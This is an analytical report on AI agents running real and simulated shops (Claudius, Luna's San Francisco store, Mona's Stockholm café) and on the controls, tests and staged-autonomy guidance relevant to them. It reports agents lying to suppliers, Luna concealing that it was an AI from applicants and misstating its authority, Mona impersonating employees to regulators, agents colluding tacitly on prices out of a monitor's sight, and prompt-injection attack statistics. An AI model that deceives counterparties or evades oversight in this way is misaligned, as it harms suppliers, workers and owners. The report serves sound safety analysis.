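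Anthropic reads a model's internal activity during tests to look for signs that it privately treats the situation as a test. Each transcript gets a score from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model did so and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says little about how the model's choices changed, or by how much. An owner can learn from the 43% figure that the test results may be off, but not whether the model is better or worse than they suggest.

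### Limits that face the wrong way

The limits in a typical shop are meant to stop an agent from spending too much, charging too little or giving things away. None of them catches an agent that cheats other people on the owner's behalf, and some make the cheating easier. Opus 5.5 lied to get the price of a soda down from $1.35 to $1.00, which would have cut the cost of 200 cans from $270 to $200 and put the payment further below any spending cap. A price floor allows a cartel to charge $3 for water, and a monthly limit on refunds has no effect if the agent doesn't pay any.

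The owner can also add limits that protect customers. A price ceiling at the checkout would restrict what a cartel could charge, though she would have to remember to raise it when her costs go up. She could have software pay small refunds automatically if the agent hasn't answered a complaint within three days, but the monthly cap on refunds would have to stay in place.

To prevent open price-fixing, she could block the agent's messages to competitors, a hard limit that would do little harm to most shops. But agents could still watch each other's posted prices and learn that nobody gains from a price cut. They could then keep prices high without messaging each other, and a monitor reading their messages would find no agreement.

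False quotes are easier to check, at least if they contain numbers. The shop's purchasing records show what it paid for a soda, so software could hold back any email that gives a supplier a different figure. Andon Labs applies a similar test after a run, but this check would happen before the email is sent. It would have caught the false $1.00 soda quote, but not Fable 5's claim that a competing distributor was quoting less, because that claim gave no figure. To catch that, a monitor would need to search the agent's inbox and find no such quote.

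Owners will also have to repeat these checks whenever they change models, which they will often have a reason to do. A year of Vending-Bench costs $810 in OpenAI fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381. An owner comparing only those figures might reasonably switch to Sol, especially if a slightly lower profit doesn't worry her. But Andon Labs caught Sol lying and never caught Astra doing so.

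A shop owner might not find out for a long time that her agent had lied to a supplier or failed to pay a refund. When Claudius gave away tungsten cubes, the loss appeared in the shop's accounts within days. But if an agent uses a false quote to get a lower price on soda, the accounts show only the lower price, and an unpaid refund just makes the month look slightly better. The supplier and the customer could alert her, but neither can see the agent's records.

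## What happened when agents ran real shops with staff and a bank card?

The agent in Anthropic's first shop had no bank card and no employees. Andon Labs gave both to Luna, the agent that has run Andon Market in San Francisco since April 2026. The store had not made a profit by September. Some of Luna's worst mistakes affected job applicants, employees and callers, whom a spending limit does not protect.

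### A lease, a card and a mission

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, and gave an AI agent called Luna a debit card and instructions to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found painters and contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants, and the store opened on 10 April. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, adds that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Luna runs the store through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card.

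Luna can spend only the money in the account, but Andon Labs could lose much more. The firm owes $270,000 in rent over three years, however the shop performs. The founders took on that obligation before Luna had made any decisions.

Luna seems to price goods better than Claudius did at first. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna told a reporter that a tungsten cube cost the store $162 and sold for $225, a margin of 28%. Its target was an average margin in the mid-30s. At a 35% margin, the store would have to sell about $21,400 of goods a month, or roughly $700 a day, just to pay the rent.

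### $60,000 left by September

Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna had spent about $13,000 by late April. Around then, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The store was still unprofitable in September, when a reporter from the local news site SFGate found that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

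The $40,000 fall in the store's balance over five months is surprisingly small. Rent for that period would be $37,500, and two full-time workers paid $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 more, before any spending on stock. Sales were so low that they could hardly have covered the difference. Andon Labs probably paid some of the bills from another account. If so, the store has lost more than the fall in its balance.

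Luna spent some of the money carelessly. It kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for merchandise and put them on sale, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). The SFGate reporter compared the stock to joke Christmas presents and saw no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, despite the good location.

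The ordering software could have prevented the mix-up over the toilet-seat covers by recording whether each item was for use or for sale.

### What Luna told applicants, staff and callers

Luna chose not to tell an applicant it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. An applicant might reasonably want to know this before taking a job. The owner can easily prevent the omission without relying on Luna's judgement, by stating the fact in every job advertisement and having software play a recorded notice at the start of every interview.

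Luna paid the two women it had hired $2 an hour less than the one man, Felix. Its stated reason was that he had more retail experience. That may be true, and experience can be a fair reason for a difference in pay. But the gap comes to $4,160 a year for a full-time worker, and a minimum-wage check would not detect it. Someone has to compare the employees' records and decide whether experience justifies the gap.

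OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports that Luna lied about what it had done at the store, watched employees, and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. An AI system wrote the entry, so it is weak evidence for the details, especially for whether Luna meant to deceive anyone. The claim that Luna watched employees is easy to believe, since it has access to the store's cameras. Luna also studies photos of the shop floor, and it has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover in them for a loose coaster and asked Felix to remove it.

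Wren, a second agent that handles the store's phone calls, told the Sherwood News reporter that someone would call back, but neither agent can make outgoing calls. Luna apologised and blamed its own briefing of Wren. The hard limit on outgoing calls prevented unwanted calls, but it did not stop Wren from promising one, and it probably made that promise harder to keep.

### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

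Soon after the store opened, Luna wrote an employee handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the store closed for hours.

By then the handbook had, in Andon Labs' word, "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but took no step that affected the employee's job. The employee also tested Luna's authority in other ways. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. When the employee announced another trip, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else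 was there to watch the store.

Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the employee. People at the firm reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and Luna told the rest of the staff. Luna then chose a replacement too hastily, recommending someone who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

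Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August as the first it knew of by an AI boss, but admitted that it had needed to remind Luna to act. Asking a manager whether somebody with this record is "still a good fit" more or less suggests the answer, so the episode doesn't show that Luna would have dismissed anyone unprompted. The human review is also a weaker test of Luna's judgement, because the firm that checked the recommendation had prompted it. The decision itself was easy to defend, and Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

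Ordinary software would have helped more than a better memory. The employee was on time for only six of the 23 shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. If the first three were unexcused and fell within 30 days, the formal warning was due then. A program that compared clock-in times with the schedule could have sent Luna and Andon Labs a message that day. It would also have given the reviewers a record that didn't depend on Luna's notes, which would matter much more if a worker denied being late.

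Whether this was the first dismissal by a machine depends on whether simpler automated systems count as bosses. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in a University of Miami law review, describes an Amazon Flex delivery driver whom an automated system cut off in 2021 after years of good work. When he complained, he received generic automated replies. That system was far simpler than Luna, and the driver had much less protection than Luna's employee.

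Staff have reacted to Luna in different ways. Felix called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when people needed time off, though the same flexibility let one employee miss the start of most shifts. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". Petersson is worried about later models, which he says developers are training to pursue goals more ruthlessly. He told the magazine Inc. that if such models can fire people, people might not want to live in the world that results.

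### Who employs the staff?

The most important control at Andon Market is that Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff Luna chose. They have guaranteed pay and full legal protection. If Luna fails to schedule someone or runs out of money, Andon Labs still owes the wages. Luna also can't fire anyone on its own, because it isn't the employer.

Luna has not always described its authority correctly. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the store opened, it said that it could "technically" fire employees. It told Sherwood News that it owned the store and that a union would bargain with it, but said in the same conversation that Andon Labs owned the store. A worker who believed that Luna was the owner could have taken a complaint to the wrong party. Nobody should have to ask an agent what powers it has, and the staff's contracts are a better source.

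Luna also described a "board" at Andon Labs that has to agree to changes in opening hours, large purchases and new policies. Combined with what others have reported, its account gives roughly this division of power:

| Decision | Luna's part | Andon Labs' part |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on the lease | None | Signed it |
| Stock, suppliers and prices | Decides, usually without prior approval | Questions some choices afterwards |
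| Shift schedules | Sets them | Steps in if something goes wrong |
| Opening hours, large purchases, policies | Proposes changes | Approves them |
| Hiring | Interviews and chooses | Becomes the legal employer |
| Dismissal | Recommended it, after a reminder | Reviewed it and carried it out |

The protection is strongest against mistakes that would lose someone their job, and much weaker for everyday treatment at work. Guaranteed pay doesn't ensure equal pay or limit how closely Luna watches the staff through the cameras.

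The board has sometimes pushed Luna towards more independence. Luna said that early on it had deferred too many decisions about prices and stock, and that a board member told it to do the analysis and decide for itself. The same person later questioned its standing order for bottled water, and Luna cancelled the order and offered free tap water instead. The board member caught a small waste that no limit would have caught, because each order was cheap and the supplier was legitimate.

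### How autonomous is the store?

Petersson said in June that the firm's businesses had no human decision-makers, Lichtenberg reported. Three months later, the SFGate reporter wrote nearly the opposite, that Luna still needed people to "rubber stamp" any decision it made. Felix, who works at the store, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

All three exaggerate, or at least describe different parts of the job. Luna wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, artist deals and schedule changes before any person saw them. If that is right, SFGate's "any decision" is too broad. But Petersson's claim fits neither the dismissal nor the approvals that Luna said it needed for large purchases.

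A log showing which decisions came from people and which from the AI could settle much of this, and someone on the discussion site Hacker News asked for one. Luna replied in a post with examples it had picked itself. A useful log would come from the software and record who first raised each decision as well as who approved it. Otherwise, the dismissal would appear as Luna's recommendation followed by human approval, with no record of the reminder that started it.

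The staff provide a check that such a log would not record. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while Felix and his colleagues do the physical work. When Luna tells Felix to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the instruction because it would leave the sales floor unattended. He is using judgement that Luna lacks, and the store probably runs better as a result. But the employee who went out for snacks was also ignoring Luna, so an owner can't count on staff to override only the bad instructions.

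Luna has more control over checkout than the business needs. The SFGate reporter wanted to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, but Felix wasn't allowed to sell it. The reporter had to order from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the store didn't sell lollipops. After a correction, Luna processed the sale. A clerk with an ordinary till would have been quicker, and Luna could still have managed stock and pricing.

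That arrangement makes more sense as research than as retail. One of the founders said in a video that the aim was not to prove that AIs should run stores but "to find out if they can". In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders denied wanting a chain of such shops and said, "we believe this future is coming regardless". Research is a fair reason to accept losses, but it also makes the store's poor results weak evidence of what a business would achieve by giving an agent only the tasks it does well.

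### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and handed it to an agent called Mona. The agent read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). It advertised for staff, turned down some applicants as underqualified for specialty coffee, and hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack at all hours.

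In its first two weeks the café had revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660. Mona showed some commercial sense in two deals. A customer paid it $952 for 300 codes, each good for one coffee, to give to strangers, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the two-week total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. The codes brought in money immediately but left the café owing 300 coffees, at about $3.17 each. The café had to cover rent, ingredients and two baristas from revenue of about $330 a day.

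Mona was much worse at routine purchasing. It missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to use an expensive grocery service instead. One of those deliveries came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. Mona also placed ten orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Software could have prevented most of this by collecting each supplier's orders into one basket and sending it before the deadline.

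Mona also bought ingredients that didn't suit the café. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. They knew enough to stop these orders if Mona had asked them first. Requiring a barista to confirm any ingredient the café has never bought before would take a few seconds each time.

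Mona's emails to city regulators were more serious because it wrote them posing as two of its employees. An official might have held the employees to statements they had never made. Checking the identity of people who write to the agent would not have caught the impersonation, because the agent was the impostor. The owner could restrict the agent to its own email address and have the mail server add a notice that an AI wrote the message. Mona could still have signed an employee's name, but the official would have had a reason to doubt it.

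Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, which is better evidence in its favour than a company's own assurance. But Lichtenberg doesn't report what the inspectors examined, and a check of equipment and contracts would not show whether Mona's poor planning was making the baristas lose their days off. Petersson rated the vending machines above the café and the store, both of which involve contractors, staff and city officials.

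### Pion: handing the method to other owners

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it would open the platform behind its own businesses to other people. The product, Pion, is an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". An owner hands a business to agents that keep working over time and have access to email, phone, banking, a web browser and secure computing environments. Andon Labs offers Pion as a research preview with a waitlist, and says it wants many more real-world experiments, in more kinds of business, than it could run alone.

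The secure computing environment and the waitlist in that description could serve as safeguards. The environment isolates the programs an agent runs, but it doesn't restrict what the agent pays through the banking tool or promises by email. The waitlist lets Andon Labs control how many businesses join and perhaps choose the less risky ones, but it doesn't affect an agent that is already running. Slashdot's account of the announcement mentions no spending cap, approval step or rule about employees.

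Pion may have such limits anyway, and a firm that has watched its own agents fail for more than a year has good reason to build them. But much of what protected people at Andon Market came from outside the software. Andon Labs employed the staff, guaranteed their pay out of its own funds, and had people who knew the agent well enough to notice that it had forgotten its handbook. A café owner who joins the preview will have to do all of this herself. If her agent overspends, she may not have another source of money for wages, and she is less likely than Backlund to know when it is describing a tool that doesn't exist.

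## Does the shopkeeper experiment show that present controls are insufficient?

The shop's history supports a serious argument against unsupervised trading, in which nobody approves an agent's actions before they take effect:

1. The shop's agents took steps that were harmful or that nobody had authorised.
2. Better models and procedures made such steps rarer but did not end them.
3. It was mostly people who prevented larger losses.
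4. People cannot check everything once agents are numerous and fast.
5. So present methods do not yet suffice for unsupervised trading.

Besides the four premises, the conclusion depends on the assumption that the shop used a fair selection of the available controls. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, but some of the premises are also too strong.

### Bad business or loss of control?

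Much of what went wrong, such as selling tungsten cubes below cost, was bad business but not dangerous. Anthropic pointed out in June 2025 that an AI doesn't have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, and that in some cases it only has to match human performance at a lower cost. The experiment didn't test a human clerk with the same customers over the same month, and those customers would probably have fooled a clerk occasionally too.

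The US standards agency NIST published a narrower definition in October 2026, in guidance written with two US security agencies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An unauthorised payment is one example. Actions directed by an adversary, for instance through prompt injection, don't count. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't.

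Here is how some of the best-known cases from Anthropic's shop and Andon Labs' other machines would probably fare under that definition:

| Event | Who prompted it | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling cubes below cost | Customers wanted cubes, and the agent chose the price | No, because no rule forbade it |
| Offering a security job at $10 an hour | A customer reported thefts, and the agent thought of hiring | A near-miss at least, because the agent had no authority to hire |
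| Agreeing to $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | The customer, Ben | No, if Ben counts as an adversary |
| Agreeing to sell MacBooks for $5 | Customers posing as staff | No |

The definition leaves out the most expensive cases, which suits its purpose of separating incidents that start with the agent from ordinary attacks on it. But it is too narrow for a shop owner, who loses the money either way and does not control an agent that any confident customer can direct.

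The shop's agents clearly took harmful steps, if those include steps that customers talked them into. This is limited evidence about more serious dangers, because the agents had few dangerous powers and refused the dangerous requests they received. But the eagerness to please that lost the shop money through discounts also helped a customer become chief executive, and it could lead an agent with access to people's bank details to do much more harm.

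### Are the models too old?

Claudius ran on three models released in 2025, and developers have since made models much more resistant to prompt injection. The shop's failure rates are therefore poor estimates of how often an agent built today would fail.

That doesn't show that today's agents can work unsupervised. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the successors of those two. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Epoch AI's work is quite different from shopkeeping, and the tests don't measure resistance to swindlers.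 But an owner who wants to stop supervising needs an agent she can leave alone, and these models fell short of that even when nobody was trying to cheat them.

A more capable model isn't always more secure, either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse a public competition to hijack agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not consistently fall as capability rose. Newer models have made some failures much rarer, but they have also introduced new ones. For example, some later models lied to suppliers in simulated trade, which was not among Claudius's known faults.

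### Who stopped the larger losses?

People caught most of the known problems. A staff member stopped the $5 MacBook sales at the purchasing step, a reviewer held back the letter to MIT, and a bystander caught another problem because they happened to know the law on onions. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its agents still needed a lot of human support, both for physical work and to get them out of trouble with customers.

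The MacBook case also counts in favour of control, because a hard limit and human approval worked together and neither depended on the model's judgement. By contrast, no control required anyone to look at the onion contract.

The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. A person had to approve the purchase, but Claudius could set prices, offer discounts and give away goods without approval. These losses show what happens when a control is missing, but they don't show that an existing control failed.

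The published cases are a selection. Andon Labs and Anthropic describe memorable examples of bad orders that were stopped, but they don't report how many bad orders reached a reviewer or what share got through. If reviewers saw forty bad orders and stopped thirty, the published stories could look much the same as if they had stopped all forty. At the *Wall Street Journal*, a PlayStation 5 got through the purchasing step although it cost several times the agent's $80 limit. The evidence supports saying that this step often stopped bad orders, but it isn't enough to estimate a rate.

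### Must a person check everything?

One person could have checked most of the sales in these experiments. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines with more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. If the average sale was $10, the machines made about 1,400 sales over several months.

An owner needs to review only what software can't easily limit, such as odd promises, unusual contracts and claims about what the shop has done. A price floor can cover the sale of a soda, and a spending cap can cover a routine restock. Suppose each shop produces five items a day that need review, and each takes three minutes. One shop needs 15 minutes of review a day, but a company with a thousand shops needs 250 hours, or more than thirty full-time reviewers, who approve too much when they get tired.

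The premise is therefore false for a corner shop and plausible for a large chain. Whether it holds also depends on how many unusual requests the owner lets the agent consider. There would be far fewer in a shop that sells only listed products.

### Controls that nobody tried

Anthropic states in a footnote that it added no new guardrails or classifiers against jailbreaks in either phase. A classifier is a program that sorts messages, for example into safe and suspicious, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to drop its restrictions. A critic can fairly object that the experimenters gave an agent few controls and then found it hard to control. Andon Labs qualified its own conclusion, saying that agents weren't ready to run businesses over long periods, "at least without significant scaffolding and guardrails".

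The missing filters would probably not have saved much money, because they are designed to catch attempts to break a model's rules, and Ben only asked for a very good deal. But other untried controls, such as a ledger that caps store credit, would have stopped him. The experiment left out most of the available controls, so the objection holds against any claim that they all fail.

A company that wants to remove supervision now is asking customers, suppliers and workers to accept a risk. It should therefore have to show that its controls work, and the fact that nobody has tested them is hardly a defence.

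Another objection is that the customers were unusually keen to cause trouble. Andon Labs reports that people at every site tried to trick its agents several times on most days. It admits that this may make the test less realistic but considers the trade-off right for now. The testers also had little to fear, whereas a stranger who cheats a real shop may be prosecuted.

On the other hand, most of the testers were playing, while a thief would be working for money and could automate the attempts. If only one customer in a thousand tried to cheat, a shop with 200 customers a day would still meet a cheat about every five days, and a successful one would come back. Agents probably lost money more often in the offices than they would in a public shop, but the office tests are a better guide to how an agent can lose money, since a trick that worked there could also work on the same agent in public.

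### What the evidence establishes

Claudius was unfit to run a shop alone, at least with the models and tools of 2025. Anthropic concluded this about both phases of the experiment, and none of the objections weakens it.

There is also good evidence that soft limits are weak. Andon Labs' agents gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, and reporters persuaded a manager agent to accept forged board papers even though its prompt put profit first. Soft limits still help somewhat, as the instruction to check prices did, and newer models follow instructions more reliably. But an owner shouldn't rely on a written rule to protect a large sum from people who profit when the agent breaks the rule.

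No combination of limits tried in the shop and its successors has been shown to be adequate for an agent with a shopkeeper's full range of powers. This does not establish that every available combination is inadequate. Showing that would require building a strong combination, letting determined people attack it and watching it fail. An owner should give up on unsupervised agents if adequate control is impossible, but if it is only unproven, she can ask how much evidence would be enough.

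### The arithmetic of clean trials

Suppose an agent handles n test transactions without a failure. If each transaction has the same chance p of failing, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n trials run without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 100 trials, that limit is about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

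A shop with 50 sales a day would take 600 days to make 30,000 sales. By then the owner would probably have changed the model, as Anthropic did twice in 2025, and results for the old model may not apply to the new one. Testing with simulated customers would be much faster, except for failures that take months to develop. In Vending-Bench, the fees for 30,000 simulated years would be about $3.1 million with GPT-6 Sol or $24.3 million with GPT-6 Astra.

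The failure rate an owner can accept also depends on how much each failure costs. If she can tolerate an average loss of 10 cents a sale and each failure costs L dollars, the failure rate must be below 0.10/L. Showing this takes about 30 × L trials without a failure.

| Cost of one failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 sales a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 30 days |
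| $500 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 300 days |
| $49,000 | 1 in 490,000 | 1,470,000 | About 80 years |

No shop could run enough tests to trust an agent that might repeat Ben's deal. If a hard limit stops the agent from giving away more than $50 in one sale, testing becomes feasible because the owner needs to know much less about the model. This is a strong reason to use hard limits even with a very good model.

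### Customers who learn

The 3/n rule holds only if future transactions resemble the trials. Dishonest customers break this condition because they choose what to say and use each reply to improve their next attempt.

Suppose an agent passes 30,000 trials with ordinary customers. Then one customer finds a sentence that always gets her a free mug, and it works for all ten colleagues who copy it. The agent's failure rate with ordinary customers may still be below 1 in 10,000, but that figure doesn't apply to people who know the sentence.

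Katherine Long of the *Wall Street Journal* sent Claudius some 140 messages, and she could use its previous answers to search for a weakness. Repeated attempts without that feedback would matter less. If every message had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling an agent, at least one of 140 would succeed about 1.4% of the time.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured the effect of this kind of learning. The best existing attack hijacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model using a sample of simulated office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks they had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and Slack settings, although they were not designed for them.

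Both tests used the same model, so an owner who had seen only the 11% result would have badly misjudged what a determined attacker could do. The percentages are out of date, but relying on one such result can still mislead an owner in the same way.

In a separate test, CAISI tried to get the agent to carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others. For a shop, an average over many kinds of fraud can hide one kind that nearly always works.

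The competition that CAISI helped analyse shows that an attack that works on one model can also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which Gray Swan published with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. According to CAISI, attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weaker models were not especially likely to work on more robust ones. An owner who picks a cheap model may therefore face attacks developed against the best ones.

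A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about 3% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Yet a single query got models to break their rules on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, and with ten queries the figure approached 100% for most models. The 3% includes the failed attempts people made while searching for an attack that worked, and someone who already has one doesn't need to repeat that search.

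An owner would learn more about the risk from dishonest customers by measuring how much effort they need to cause a loss. She could pay skilled testers, tell them how the shop works and let them try to extract money as often as they like. Few thieves will bother if the testers need a week to get $50, but if they can get $5,000 in ten minutes, the number of clean sales beforehand hardly matters. Hard limits need a different test, in which programmers inspect the code that compares a refund with its cap. If that code is correct, the cap will hold even against messages nobody has thought of yet.

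### Widening an agent's authority in stages

Official guidance in 2026 favours giving agents authority gradually. In May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to widen their access and independence in phases, and to reduce both after failures. They also say that the organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

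In one of their examples, a purchasing agent's authority grows without anyone choosing to widen it. A company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

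IMDA, the Singapore regulator, suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. It also describes four levels of human involvement, ordered from least to most agent autonomy. At the first, the agent proposes and a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the agent and the person work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures. At the fourth, a person observes and may audit the agent's actions later.

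The Australian centre and its partners also point out a difficulty. They recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more authority, but they warn that current tests can change their results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. These gaps, they write, can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An owner can work around this to some extent by making each stage small enough that she can afford to be wrong about it. For a shop, the stages might look like this:

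| Stage | What the agent may do alone | What a person approves | Most it can give away or spend in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies and orders | Everything | $0 |
| 2 | Sell at listed prices | Refunds, credit and stock orders | $0 |
| 3 | Also grant refunds of up to $50 each | Larger refunds, credit and stock orders | $500 |
| 4 | Also restock from known suppliers | New suppliers, credit, contracts and hiring | $800 |

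The software would enforce the weekly totals. During the second stage, the agent would propose refunds and the owner would decide on them, which would give her evidence about the third stage. Ordinary sales wouldn't tell her much about how the agent handles refunds. With 200 refund requests a month, she would need seven and a half months to collect 1,500 proposals, so she might add invented claims to collect them faster. She would also have testers attack the refund tool before she switched it on, and she would return the agent to an earlier stage if it caused a serious loss or she changed its model.

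NIST likewise recommends that people and AI systems attack an agent's controls before anyone deploys them. It also recommends that, after an incident, the organisation verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. This guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though NIST notes that it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its advice to set criteria for near-misses would suit a shop. If the refund tool blocks twenty requests above $50 in a month, the owner learns about the agent's judgement without losing money and has a good reason not to raise the cap.

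None of this is a finished standard, so for now each owner has to choose her own threshold. IMDA tells companies to test repeatedly and on varied data to find rare behaviour, but it sets no number of trials. When Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, IMDA was still writing guidelines for testing agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In the US, NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in February, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists testing, evaluation and assurance among the initiative's subjects. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft set of terms for attacks on agents and their remedies, and is taking comments until 18 December.

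She also has to be careful about using a good record at one stage to predict the next. An agent that can refund $50 may attract a few opportunists, but raising the limit to $5,000 makes it worth a professional fraudster's time. The work can change too, as it did when Summer Yue's email agent moved from a small test inbox to her real one.
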